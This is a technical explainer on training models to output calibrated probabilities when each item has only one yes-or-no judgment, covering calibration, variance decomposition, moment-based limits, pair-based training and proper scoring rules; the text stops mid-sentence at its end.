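# Learning calibrated probabilities from one sampled judgment per example

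## The problem: one judgment per item, and a rate to predict

Many datasets hold a single yes-or-no answer for each case, such as one person's vote between two texts, the outcome of one forecast question, or the result of one run of an experiment. A model trained on such data can predict either the answer itself or the probability that the answer is yes. Weather forecasters and medical statisticians worked on predicting probabilities for decades, and the problem now matters for language models too, because developers train them on human votes and use them to judge other models' answers. Predicting the probability is difficult because the data contain only 0s and 1s, never the probability itself.

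Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, and 70% of some population prefers B while the other 30% prefers A. The dataset holds only one vote on this question, from one member of that population. The vote is for B with probability 0.7 and for A otherwise, and the 70% can't be read from it in either case. The goal is a model that still assigns B a probability of 0.7.

An item, x, is everything the model receives as input, here the question with its two answers. A judgment, Y, is one binary response to an item, with 1 for B and 0 for A. The preference rate, q(x), is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the target population answers 1 on item x, so q(x) = 0.7 in the example. The report, p(x), is the probability that the model (or a human forecaster) gives for the item.

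Given the item, the judgment is a Bernoulli draw: the toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability q(x). Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train language models to compare pairs of answers, and they build the rate up from individual people. Let h stand for a person and q_h(x) for the probability that this person chooses B on item x. Then

q(x) = the average of q_h(x) over all people h in the population, and Y given x ~ Bernoulli(q(x)).

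If everyone has a fixed opinion, each q_h(x) is 0 or 1 and q(x) is the share of people who prefer B. But people also waver. If every person picks B with probability 0.7, the rate is 0.7. The rate is also 0.7 if half the people pick B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. A single vote from a random person has the same distribution in both cases. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) treats the population as a mixture of beliefs, each with its own share of people and its own pattern of choices, and objects that one pooled number loses this structure. The loss matters for some purposes, but even the pooled rate is hard to estimate.

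One judgment is an unbiased but very poor estimate of the rate. In the example, its average value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, but the single recorded judgment is either 1 or 0, so it is off by either 0.3 or 0.7.

### Calibration and item-level accuracy

Reports are calibrated if, among items given the report c, a fraction c of judgments are 1. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | p(X) = c) = c for every value c that the model uses. Item-level accuracy is a stronger standard, which requires the report p(x) to be close to the preference rate q(x) for each item. The average of (p(x) − q(x))² measures how close they are.

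Perfect item-level accuracy implies calibration, as Li and colleagues note. If every report equals its item's rate, all the items with a report of 0.7 have a rate of 0.7, and about 70% of their judgments are 1. The converse is false, because a forecaster who always reports the overall average is calibrated but inaccurate on every item whose rate differs from that average.

Imagine 100 questions. On 50 of them, the lopsided ones, 90% of people prefer B. On the other 50, the divisive ones, people split evenly. The overall average is 70%. Three forecasters give their reports:

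| Forecaster | Report on lopsided questions (q = 0.9) | Report on divisive questions (q = 0.5) | Mean report | Calibrated? | Average of (p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the overall average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Knows each rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes | 0 |
| Confuses the two kinds of question | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | No | 0.16 |

The forecaster who always states 0.7 should see 45 + 25 = 70 votes for B in 100, which matches the stated rate, but is off by 0.2 on every question. A correct mean report is a weaker property than calibration, since the confused forecaster has a correct mean without being calibrated.

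Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives a starker example, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster announces 50% every evening; another has a crystal ball and announces 0% or 100%, always correctly. Both are calibrated. *Calibeating* (2022) shows how little calibration separates them: the 50% forecaster's squared calibration gap is zero after any even number of days and 1/(4t²) after an odd number t, which is about 0.002 by day eleven. Dawid tells them apart by checking calibration on subsets of days, which requires someone to think of the right subset. On odd-numbered days, the 50% forecaster still averages 50%, but it rains either always or never. The same check catches the constant forecaster in the table, whose reports on the lopsided questions average 0.7 when the true figure is 0.9.

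A calibrated probability can be far from an individual's actual risk. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer-risk model that gives a group of patients a probability of 0.6. Half of that group might all have cancer, while the other half has a rate of only 20%. The average is still 60%, so the model passes the calibration check, but patients in the second half are told a risk three times their actual rate.

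The literature does not use these words consistently. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call the weaker property "moderate" calibration in *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers. Their "strong" calibration, which they regard as utopian, requires the right risk at every combination of predictor values. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, defines a calibrated classifier as one that matches the true label distribution on each input, which is the same as item-level accuracy.

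Calibration still matters. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of ten-year heart-disease risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, but one, NICE Framingham, overestimated the risks. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

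### The random judge

Everything so far assumes that the votes were collected by choosing a target population and then, for each item, drawing a judge at random from that population, independently of the item. The expected judgment on item x is then q(x). If the votes were collected another way, the data may describe some other rate.

An item's rate depends on which population of judges we choose. The relevant judges might be customers for a chatbot's tone, or dermatologists for a photograph of a skin lesion. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines its target as the probability that a randomly selected expert would give each label.

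Judges must be chosen independently of the item, so they can't be matched to questions. In the earlier example, half the population picks B with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If only people from the first half judge questions of this type, the votes will average 0.9, and no training method can recover 0.7 without further information. The judge must also be drawn afresh for each item. If one person labels the whole dataset, the model will learn that person's opinions, even if the person was chosen at random.

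Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, state essentially the same assumption, that people label a given text independently, all from one distribution that belongs to the text. They also worry that in practice careless or spamming annotators produce disagreement too, and a dataset does not mark which votes are theirs. Strictly defined, the rate includes the carelessness of anyone in the population.

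### Where single judgments come from

Crowdsourced votes are the most familiar source of data with one judgment per item. On LMArena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed language models, and picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses a release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025, with one observed outcome per conversation. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) lists 32,980 conversations and the same number of comparisons for an older collection from the same site.

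A yes-or-no dataset built from these votes has no label for ties. If it drops them, q(x) describes only the votes that picked a winner. The visitor who votes also wrote the prompt, so the judge is not independent of the item, and q(x) reflects the judgments of the kind of people who ask that kind of question.

Paid annotation also often collects only one judgment for most items. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses four preference datasets, one of which has a single labeller for most comparisons and several independent judgments for only a small subset. The obvious reason is cost. ChaosNLI, a dataset about what people infer from short texts, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 in all. Jiang and colleagues describe labelling on this scale as often prohibitively expensive.

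An event cannot be repeated to get a second outcome, however large the budget. A course of fertility treatment leads to a live birth or it does not, and tomorrow's weather happens once. Experiments fall in between, because a laboratory could repeat an assay on the same compound but may run it only once per compound if it screens thousands.

For events, it is also unclear which group's rate to use. In the example of the two answers, one could in principle find q(x) by asking everybody. Dawid contrasts such counts with the risk that a particular man, Sam, will die in the next twelve months. A statistician can use the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and a few other habits. Each further characteristic changes the answer and shrinks the group, until only Sam is left. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every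 probability depends on such a choice of description. His example is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie, presumably the frequency among women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have given a different number.

We can use event data without settling the philosophical question. We read q(x) as the frequency of yes among cases with the description x, and replace the random judge with a random case from that group. The definition of q then depends on the description, so a more detailed description gives a different q.

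### Why the rate and not the majority verdict

If 51% of one population and 99% of another prefer answer B to the alternative, the majority verdict is B in both. But if everyone gets B, 49 out of 100 people in the first population would have preferred the other answer, compared with 1 out of 100 in the second. A developer choosing a default for everybody, or deciding whether to offer both versions, needs to know which case applies. This requires the rate at which people prefer B, which can't be recovered from the majority verdict. Comparing the rate with 0.5 also gives the verdict.

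Decisions often depend on whether a probability exceeds a threshold other than one half. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1, getting wet without one has a loss of 3, and the other outcomes have a loss of 0. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p exceeds 0.25. At p = 0.3, a dry day is the most likely outcome, but someone who hears only "dry" and leaves the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.9 instead of 0.7.

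Training on majority labels makes a model's probabilities measurably worse. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a cluster of ambiguous points on which annotators split 70 to 30, so the majority label there is always the same class. They trained a small network on majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency over bins of similar predictions. The correction cut this error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split, because the fitted number pushed the network towards certainty on points where 0.7 was the right answer.

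Majority labels distort evaluation in the same way. Baan and colleagues used part of ChaosNLI to score an "oracle" that predicts the exact split among the 100 human labels for each item. Scored against majority votes, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary fine-tuned language model. Temperature scaling lowered the model's ECE to 0.03, although its average distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. ChaosNLI's items were selected for borderline agreement, so the distortion would be smaller on ordinary data, but in the same direction.

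There is a fair case for using the majority verdict when a question has one right answer and people differ because some of them make mistakes, as in arithmetic. Disagreements about which chatbot answer is better mostly don't come from mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) sorted the disagreements in human preference datasets into ten categories and traced most of them to underspecified tasks or the style of the response, on which people can reasonably differ.

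One judgment per item is not enough to determine the majority verdict. On a question where judgments split 51/49, a single judgment goes against the majority almost half the time.

### How a 0 or a 1 can teach a rate

A model can estimate q(x) from a single vote on x because it fits one function to all the items, so votes on similar items also inform the estimate. Among 1,000 questions with rates near 0.7, for example, about 700 votes are 1, and a model that treats those questions alike will learn to predict about 0.7 for each. No item has to occur twice. Höltgen gives the example of weather simulations, whose detailed inputs may never repeat but whose forecasts can still be calibrated.

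Tao and colleagues found direct support for this on three image benchmarks and one text benchmark. When they fitted the temperature to one sampled label per example, the result matched a fit to the full label distributions. This is an easy case because the method uses the whole dataset to learn a single number. A model that must learn a different rate for each kind of item also has to tell the kinds apart. When it can't, a prediction of 50% may stand for a fair coin or, as *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes, for two coins with opposite biases.

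## What single judgments can and cannot reveal

Suppose a model reports 0.5 for several thousand items, and half of their judgments are 1. Every item might have a preference rate of 0.5, or the group might combine items with very different rates. With one judgment per item, more data of the same kind will never show which is true.

A model computes its report from certain features of the item, φ(x), so two items with the same features get the same report. As the dataset grows, the fraction of 1s among items with the features φ approaches

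E[Y | φ(X) = φ] = E[q(X) | φ(X) = φ].

The right-hand side is the average preference rate of those items. Single judgments determine this average and nothing else about the rates in the group. In the earlier example of 50 lopsided questions (q = 0.9) and 50 divisive ones (q = 0.5), a model with no feature that separates the two kinds can learn only the average, 0.7. With such a feature, it can learn both rates from single judgments.

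### Two worlds with identical data

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of doctors who judge from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. A model reports 50% for a large group of scans that it cannot tell apart. In world 1, every scan is ambiguous, and half of all doctors would recommend a cast for it (q = 0.5). In world 2, half the scans clearly call for a cast (q = 1) and the other half clearly don't (q = 0).

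If one doctor judges each scan, the judgments in both worlds behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Any given sequence of judgments is equally likely in both worlds, so even a billion scans would not help us tell them apart.

Now a second doctor judges each scan independently of the first:

| Pair of judgments | World 1 (every q = 0.5) | World 2 (half q = 0, half q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 25% | 50% |
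| 01 | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |

A single pair that disagrees rules out world 2. In world 1, ten pairs would all agree with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Milder variation is harder to detect. If half the scans had a rate of 0.4 and half a rate of 0.6, 48% of pairs would disagree instead of 50%, and that gap would reach two standard errors only after about 2,500 pairs.

Researchers call the uncertainty in world 1 aleatoric, because it comes from the judgments themselves, and the uncertainty in world 2 epistemic, because it comes from the model's failure to tell the scans apart. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, illustrate the contrast with Rubin's vase, a drawing that people see either as a vase or as two faces. A classifier might report 50% for a set of ambiguous drawings, or for a mixture of clear vases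 and clear faces that it hasn't learned to distinguish. If the average rate in such a group is m, the variance of a judgment splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

The total is 0.25 in both worlds, but it is entirely aleatoric in world 1 and entirely epistemic in world 2. Single judgments determine only the total. Two judgments of the same item disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the disagreement rate among pairs is twice the aleatoric part. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total gives the epistemic part.

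A developer who knows the split can judge whether the model is worth improving. Nobody can improve on a report of 0.5 in world 1, while a better model could be right about every scan in world 2. The average squared gap between report and judgment is 0.25 in both worlds, so the model's score on a test set of single judgments doesn't show whether a better model is possible.

The error of a model's probability can't be measured directly on real data with one outcome per case. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating the cases. They generate short memos about invented paper submissions, companies and audits of AI systems, using processes whose probabilities they can calculate exactly. One submission, for example, has a 0.860 chance of acceptance given the information in its memo. They can then measure a model's error by comparing its probability with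 the exact one.

### One more judgment, one more moment

The two worlds are a special case of a general result. We can describe the distribution of the rate q across a population of items by its moments. The first moment is the average of q, the second is the average of q², and so on. Tian, Kong and Valiant showed in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) that t judgments per item reveal only the first t moments.

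The argument is short. Let K be the number of 1s among an item's t judgments. Across the population,

Pr(K = k) = C(t, k) × E[q^k (1 − q)^(t − k)],

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgments out of t. Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of q no higher than t, so the first t moments fix all these probabilities. If two distributions of rates share their first t moments, they generate the same data. Conversely, k judgments of an item are all 1 with probability q^k, so the share of items for which this happens estimates the k-th moment. For t = 1, the data consist of the share of 1s, which estimates only the mean.

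More judgments per item help, but different populations can still be indistinguishable with three. Suppose half the items in population A have a rate of 0.25 and half have 0.75, while in population B one eighth have a rate of 0, three quarters have 0.5, and one eighth have 1. Both populations have a mean of 0.5, and in both, two judgments of the same item are both 1 for 31.25% of items. Their third moments also match because both distributions are symmetric around 0.5, so it takes four judgments per item to distinguish them. All four are 1 for 16.0% of items in A and 17.2% in B.

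Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimated distribution with the earth mover's distance, the average amount the rates must shift to turn one distribution into the other. Worlds 1 and 2 are 0.5 apart, since every item has to move from 0.5 to one of the ends. Any estimate based on single judgments must therefore be at least 0.25 away from one of the two worlds. For any number t of judgments per item, there are two distributions that share their first t moments but are still about 1/(2t) apart. The worst-case expected error of any method is therefore above 1/(4t), however many items the dataset contains.

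Good methods come within a constant factor of this limit. The obvious method, which takes each item's fraction of 1s as its rate, has an error that shrinks like 1/√t. With enough items, matching the moments reduces the error to the order of 1/t. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved that maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable, achieves the same order of error. They trace the problem to the 1960s, when the psychologist F. M. Lord wanted to estimate the spread of ability in a population from a test with few questions.

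Tian and colleagues used their method to test whether every litter of puppies has the same chance of producing males, or whether some litters lean male and others female. Each litter is an item and each puppy is a judgment. One puppy per litter would show only that about half of all puppies are male. From a Norwegian Kennel Club dataset of about 8,000 litters, they used those with at least ten puppies and estimated a first moment of 0.497 and a second moment of 0.249. If every litter had a rate of exactly one half, the second moment would be 0.25, and any spread around one half would raise it. They concluded that the data were indistinguishable from a single rate of one half, though a larger dataset might reveal a small variation.

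Knowing the distribution also improves the estimate for each item. Suppose we toss many coins twice each, and the four possible outcomes are equally common. Almost all the coins must then be close to fair, so a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair, even though its own record is 100% heads.

### Why more data does not bring a guarantee

In the X-ray example, the model couldn't distinguish the scans. Real scans differ in thousands of pixels, so a flexible enough model could distinguish any two of them. If we knew the full joint distribution of items and judgments, we could then calculate q(x), the average judgment on item x, for every item. But we have only a finite sample, in which each scan occurs once.

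Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked what such a sample can guarantee. Consider a procedure that takes n single judgments and returns, for a new item, an interval meant to contain its rate. We require the interval to contain the rate at least 90% of the time, averaged over datasets and new items, whatever the distribution of items and however the rate varies among them. Barber proved a lower bound on the expected length of these intervals. If the rate is in fact the same number r for every item, and r lies between α and 0.5, an interval that misses with probability at most α has an expected length of at least

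1 − α/(2r).

For r = 0.5 and α = 0.1 this is 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample size n does not appear in the formula, so more judgments would not shorten the interval. We could do equally well without any data by returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

The lower bound on the expected length is smaller when rates are close to 0 or 1. It is 0.83 for a constant rate of 0.3 and 0.5 for a constant rate of 0.1. When rates vary between 0.1 and 0.9, the expected length is still at least 0.5.

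The proof constructs a second world that nobody could distinguish from the first. Here is the argument for a constant rate of 0.5 and 1,000 judgments:

1. Draw a list of a billion items from the original source. Give each a secret rate, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The list defines a jagged world, in which items come at random from the list and judgments follow the secret rates.
2. Sample 1,001 items from the list: 1,000 to learn from and one new item. The chance that any item comes up twice is below one in a thousand.
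3. Without repeats, each judgment is 1 with probability 0.5, because the secret rates average 0.5, and the judgments are independent. The data look exactly like data from the world with a constant rate.
4. Our procedure must work in every world, including the jagged one. Its interval must therefore contain the new item's secret rate at least 90% of the time. But the data hold no information about that rate, and an interval of length L contains a uniformly random number with probability L. So the average length must be at least 0.9, apart from a small correction for repeats that disappears as the list grows.

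The same construction works if the secret rates are all 0 or 1. The interval must then contain the new item's judgment itself at least 90% of the time, so giving a valid interval for the rate is no easier than giving a valid prediction of the judgment.

The theorem requires each individual item to have zero probability of appearing, so repeats are negligible. If the same 100 questions kept coming up, we could count the votes on each.

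Despite this result, a model can still learn accurate rates from single judgments, though there may be no way to certify their accuracy from the data alone. In the constant world, an ordinary model would soon predict close to 0.5 for every item, which is correct. Barber constructs a valid interval procedure around such a model, and the intervals stay long even though the model's predictions converge to the true rates.

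### What assumptions restore, and who checks them

In the jagged world, two nearly identical items can have completely different rates. Most people would rule out such a bizarre world, and doing so makes learning possible. Barber lists standard results on how fast the error of a report falls as the number of single judgments, n, grows, given d features. If the rate can change only gradually as the features change, averaging the judgments of the most similar items gives an error of order n^(−1/(2 + d)). If the rates follow a logistic model, in which a weighted sum of the features determines the rate, fitting that model gives an error of order √(d/n).

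With a million judgments, and ignoring constant factors, the error under the smoothness assumption is about 0.01 with one feature and 0.32 with ten. The logistic model, if it is correct, reduces the error with ten features to about 0.003. The problem is also easier when items vary along only a few directions, because d is then the number of those directions instead of the number of features.

Whether rates are smooth depends on how we represent the items. Adding the single word "not" to an answer may reverse most people's preference, so rates are not smooth in the number of words changed. They might be smooth in the features a language model computes from the text.

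Single judgments can refute an assumption about how the rate of positive judgments varies. If a model reports 0.5 for every scan, but 90% of the judgments on wrist scans are 1, the rate is not constant. But single judgments can't confirm that no further variation remains, because any dataset produced by rates that change smoothly could also have been produced by rates that jump between similar scans.

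A wrong assumption can lead a model to make wrong predictions with high confidence. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson and colleagues fit several methods to an artificial curve of rates with both slow and rapid variation. An ensemble, which trains several networks and measures uncertainty by their disagreement, indicated very little uncertainty while missing the rapid variation. Its networks agreed because they had all smoothed over the same detail. A Gaussian process, which explicitly assumes a degree of smoothness, failed on the same part of the curve.

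Training a network to output its own epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. Bengs and colleagues showed in 2022 that minimising a loss on ordinary labels doesn't reward a model for reporting this uncertainty faithfully. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this is because we never observe samples from the distribution of the rates themselves.

### Training on pairs

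A second judgment per item provides the missing information. Johnson and colleagues have the model output two numbers, a report p and a variance v. They call the model second-order calibrated if, among the items it treats alike, the true rates have mean p and variance v. Ordinary calibration only requires the mean to match. For the ambiguous scans, the correct p is 0.5 in both worlds, but the correct v is 0 in world 1 and 0.25 in world 2.

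To train such a model, they collect two independent judgments of each item and have the network predict the pair. For yes-or-no judgments it outputs four probabilities, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and training minimises minus the logarithm of the probability given to the pair that occurred. The report is then the predicted probability that the first judgment is 1, and the variance is

v = Pr(11) − p².

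The same quantity can be written as v = p(p′ − p), where p′ is the model's probability that the second judgment is 1 after it has seen that the first was 1. The paper's title refers to this form by analogy with a student who knows the answer and so gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's. A model that has the right rate likewise gains nothing from seeing one of the two judgments. In world 1, p′ stays at 0.5 and v is 0. In world 2, p′ rises to 1 and v = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With half the scans at 0.4 and half at 0.6, p′ is 0.52 and v is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 by which each scan differs from the average. Johnson and colleagues proved that calibrated predictions of pairs yield second-order calibrated means and variances, and that the reverse also holds.

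The two judgments in each pair must be sampled separately. If the second is just a copy of the first, the model learns that the two always match, so it treats every example as world 2 and gives v = p(1 − p). *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes the general point that pair models can estimate only the total uncertainty without a true second response.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each with labels from at least 50 people. They treated the split among those labels as the true rates. They compared each method's predicted variance with the actual squared error of its reports, summed over the ten classes. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled image centres. SNGP in the table is a network design with a built-in estimate of uncertainty.

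| Method | Predicted error, original task | Actual error, original task | Predicted error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, own estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

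The ensemble predicted the same small error on both tasks, although its actual error almost tripled from one to the other. The pair-trained SNGP model's predicted error was within 0.003 of its actual error on both. Pair training improved SNGP's estimate of its own error but did not make its reports more accurate. The comparison is fair in that every method had the same labels, with the other methods treating the two labels of an image as separate examples. Some pair-trained models overfitted and produced negative variances, which the researchers discouraged with an added penalty.

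### How pairs escape Barber's limit

Barber's argument fails with two judgments per item, because agreement within pairs can then distinguish constant rates from rates that vary between items. Half of all pairs agree when every rate is 0.5, but two thirds agree when the unknown rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A procedure can use this difference to return short intervals when the rates are constant and long ones when they vary.

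Johnson and colleagues turned this into a guarantee that makes no assumption about how the rates vary, and doesn't even require the model to be calibrated. They start with a model that gives p and v, and use a separate set of pairs to check how far the actual squared errors exceed v. From these they compute a correction factor γ. For a new item, the chance that the true rate differs from the report by

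√(γ × max(v, ε) / β)

or more is at most β, where ε is a small floor that keeps the calculation stable. With a floor of 0.0004, a v no larger than that, and a γ close to 1, the 95% interval (β = 0.05) extends about 0.09 on either side of the report, for a length of 0.18. Single judgments would require an expected length of at least 0.95 for a constant rate of 0.5. The guarantee can fail if the set of pairs happens to be unrepresentative, with a probability that the user fixes in advance, and getting γ close to 1 with so low a floor takes a very large set.

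Like Barber's, the guarantee holds on average over items. In world 2, v is 0.25 and the interval runs from 0 to 1, which is correct for a model that can't tell the scans apart. Pairs show that the model is missing a feature, but they don't supply it. For a new scan that no doctor has seen, the model's best report is still 0.5.

### Beyond two judgments

The mean and variance don't describe the whole distribution, as populations A and B showed. Ahdritz and colleagues define higher-order calibration, which requires the model to output a full distribution of rates that matches the true distribution among items that receive the same prediction. With k judgments per item, they can check a weaker version, k-th order calibration, which compares the predicted and actual distributions of the fraction of 1s among the k judgments. This comparison gives the first k moments of the distribution of rates.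 Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and second-order calibration is k = 2.

Researchers can extend a model trained on single judgments so that it reports a mixture of fractions instead of a single probability. They group items by the model's original report, collect k judgments for a sample of items in each group, and compute the fraction of 1s for each sampled item. The new output for the group is the observed mixture of these fractions. With k = 2, if 30 of 100 sampled scans in a group get two 0s, 40 get one 0 and one 1, and 30 get two 1s, the new output puts weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the fractions 0, 0.5 and 1. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the same method to decide how to route inputs. Only the calibration set needs repeated judgments, and it can be small.

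The raw mixture is a crude estimate when k is small. Every scan in world 1 has a rate of 0.5, but half of its pairs average 0 or 1. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a bound of 1/(2√k) on the distance between the mixture and the true distribution of rates, which is 0.35 for pairs and 0.05 for 100 judgments. Two judgments are enough for the variance split, however, because q(1 − q) contains no power of q above the second. Measures of uncertainty that involve higher powers, such as entropy, need more. When the researchers used entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, their estimates kept improving well beyond k = 2.

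The images at the two extremes make sense. Those with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in close-up, and people had identified them easily. Most of the images with mainly aleatoric uncertainty were blurred or otherwise ambiguous, though a few, such as one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear but had divided the annotators.

None of this works for one-off events, and Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limitation as inherent to the task. For such events, any claim about how much rates vary within a group requires assumptions or better features.

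### Wavering people and divided populations

In the X-ray example, the second doctor is a different person from the first. Using different doctors is the right way to find out how rates vary between items, but it doesn't show why a single item has the rate it does. As in the earlier example, a rate of 0.7 can come from people who all waver or from people with fixed but opposing opinions.

No number of votes from different people can separate these cases. Each new person picks B with probability q(x) = 0.7, independently of the others, so every sequence of votes has the same probability in both cases. What separates them is a second judgment of the same item by the same person:

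| Population, all with q = 0.7 | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks B with probability 0.7 | 42% | 42% |
| Half pick B with probability 0.9, half with 0.5 | 42% | 34% |
| 70% always pick B, 30% never do | 42% | 0% |

This is the two-worlds problem again, with people in place of items. If q_h is again the probability that person h picks B, then

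q(1 − q) = E[q_h(1 − q_h)] + Var(q_h),

where the average and the variance run over the population. The first term on the right measures wavering and the second measures division. In the middle row of the table, 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04. Disagreement between different people estimates the left-hand side, and a person's disagreement with their own earlier answer estimates the wavering.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to tailor answers to different users. If the population is divided, a chatbot could satisfy everyone by giving each group the answer it prefers, but this won't work if everyone wavers in the same way, because there are no groups to find.

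Some datasets record who cast each vote, which helps only partly. A person who votes one way on a question and the opposite way on a very similar one may be wavering, or may care about the small difference between the two. To tell which, we would have to assume that the person's rates are smooth, just as we did for items.

Repeating the exact question is safer, but the calculation assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it for consistency, which would make them look more decided than they are. A longer gap between the questions reduces this effect but gives people time to change their minds, which would look like wavering.

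## Choosing a scoring rule

Training on single judgments requires a scoring rule, a loss that compares the reported probability p with a judgment of 0 or 1. A scoring rule is proper if, for every preference rate q, reporting p = q minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if p = q is always the only report that does.

### Why one judgment is enough

The Brier score is (p − Y)². The judgment is 1 with probability q, for a loss of (1 − p)², and 0 otherwise, for a loss of p². The expected loss is therefore

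E(p − Y)² = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the squared error of the report. It is zero only at p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the judgment. It doesn't depend on p, so even a model that reports q exactly can't get an expected score below it.

The same holds on average over a dataset. A model that minimises its expected squared distance from the judgments also minimises its expected squared distance from the rates. If the model can't distinguish some items, its best prediction for each of them is their average rate.

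Individual judgments often push the model's report p away from the rate q, but the average push is toward q. The derivative of the Brier score with respect to p is 2(p − Y), where Y is the judgment. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.7. Seven judgments in ten are 1, and each pushes p up by an amount proportional to 0.2. The other three are 0, and each pushes p down by an amount proportional to 1.8. The average push is downward, and its size is 0.3 × 1.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals 2(p − q).

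Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, trained a small language model on one simulated outcome per question, then compared its reports with the true rates, which they never showed it. In their simulation, an agent attempts a move, but with a known probability a different, random move replaces it, so the chance of avoiding a collision can be calculated exactly. The squared distance between the model's reports and the true rates, summed over yes and no, averaged 0.025, compared with 0.096 for giving the same probability for every question. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.11 and 0.22 in the probability of yes.

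The noise floor cancels when we compare two models on the same items, but we can't tell from one model's score alone whether a better model is possible.

The log loss is −log p if the judgment is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. Its expected value also splits into a noise floor and an excess:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p),

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

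H(q) is the entropy of the judgment, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p. To show that the excess is never negative, we use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1:

−KL(q‖p) = q log(p/q) + (1 − q) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + (q − p) = 0.

Equality requires p = q, so the log loss is strictly proper too. Here are both losses for an item with q = 0.7, using natural logarithms:

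| Report p | Expected Brier score | Excess over the floor | Expected log loss | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 0.084 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | infinite | infinite |

If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are both off by 0.2, so their expected Brier scores are equal. Expected log loss exceeds its minimum by almost twice as much for 0.9 as for 0.5, because 0.9 is closer to certainty.

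If a judgment has a 70% chance of being 1, a report of 0.7 gets a better Brier score on average than a report of 0.9. But 0.9 scores better whenever the judgment is 1, so it scores better on most examples. The difference between their mean scores reaches two standard errors only after about 84 judgments.

### Scores that reward exaggeration

The most obvious reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the judgment and 0 if it doesn't. If the model chooses B with probability p, its expected reward is

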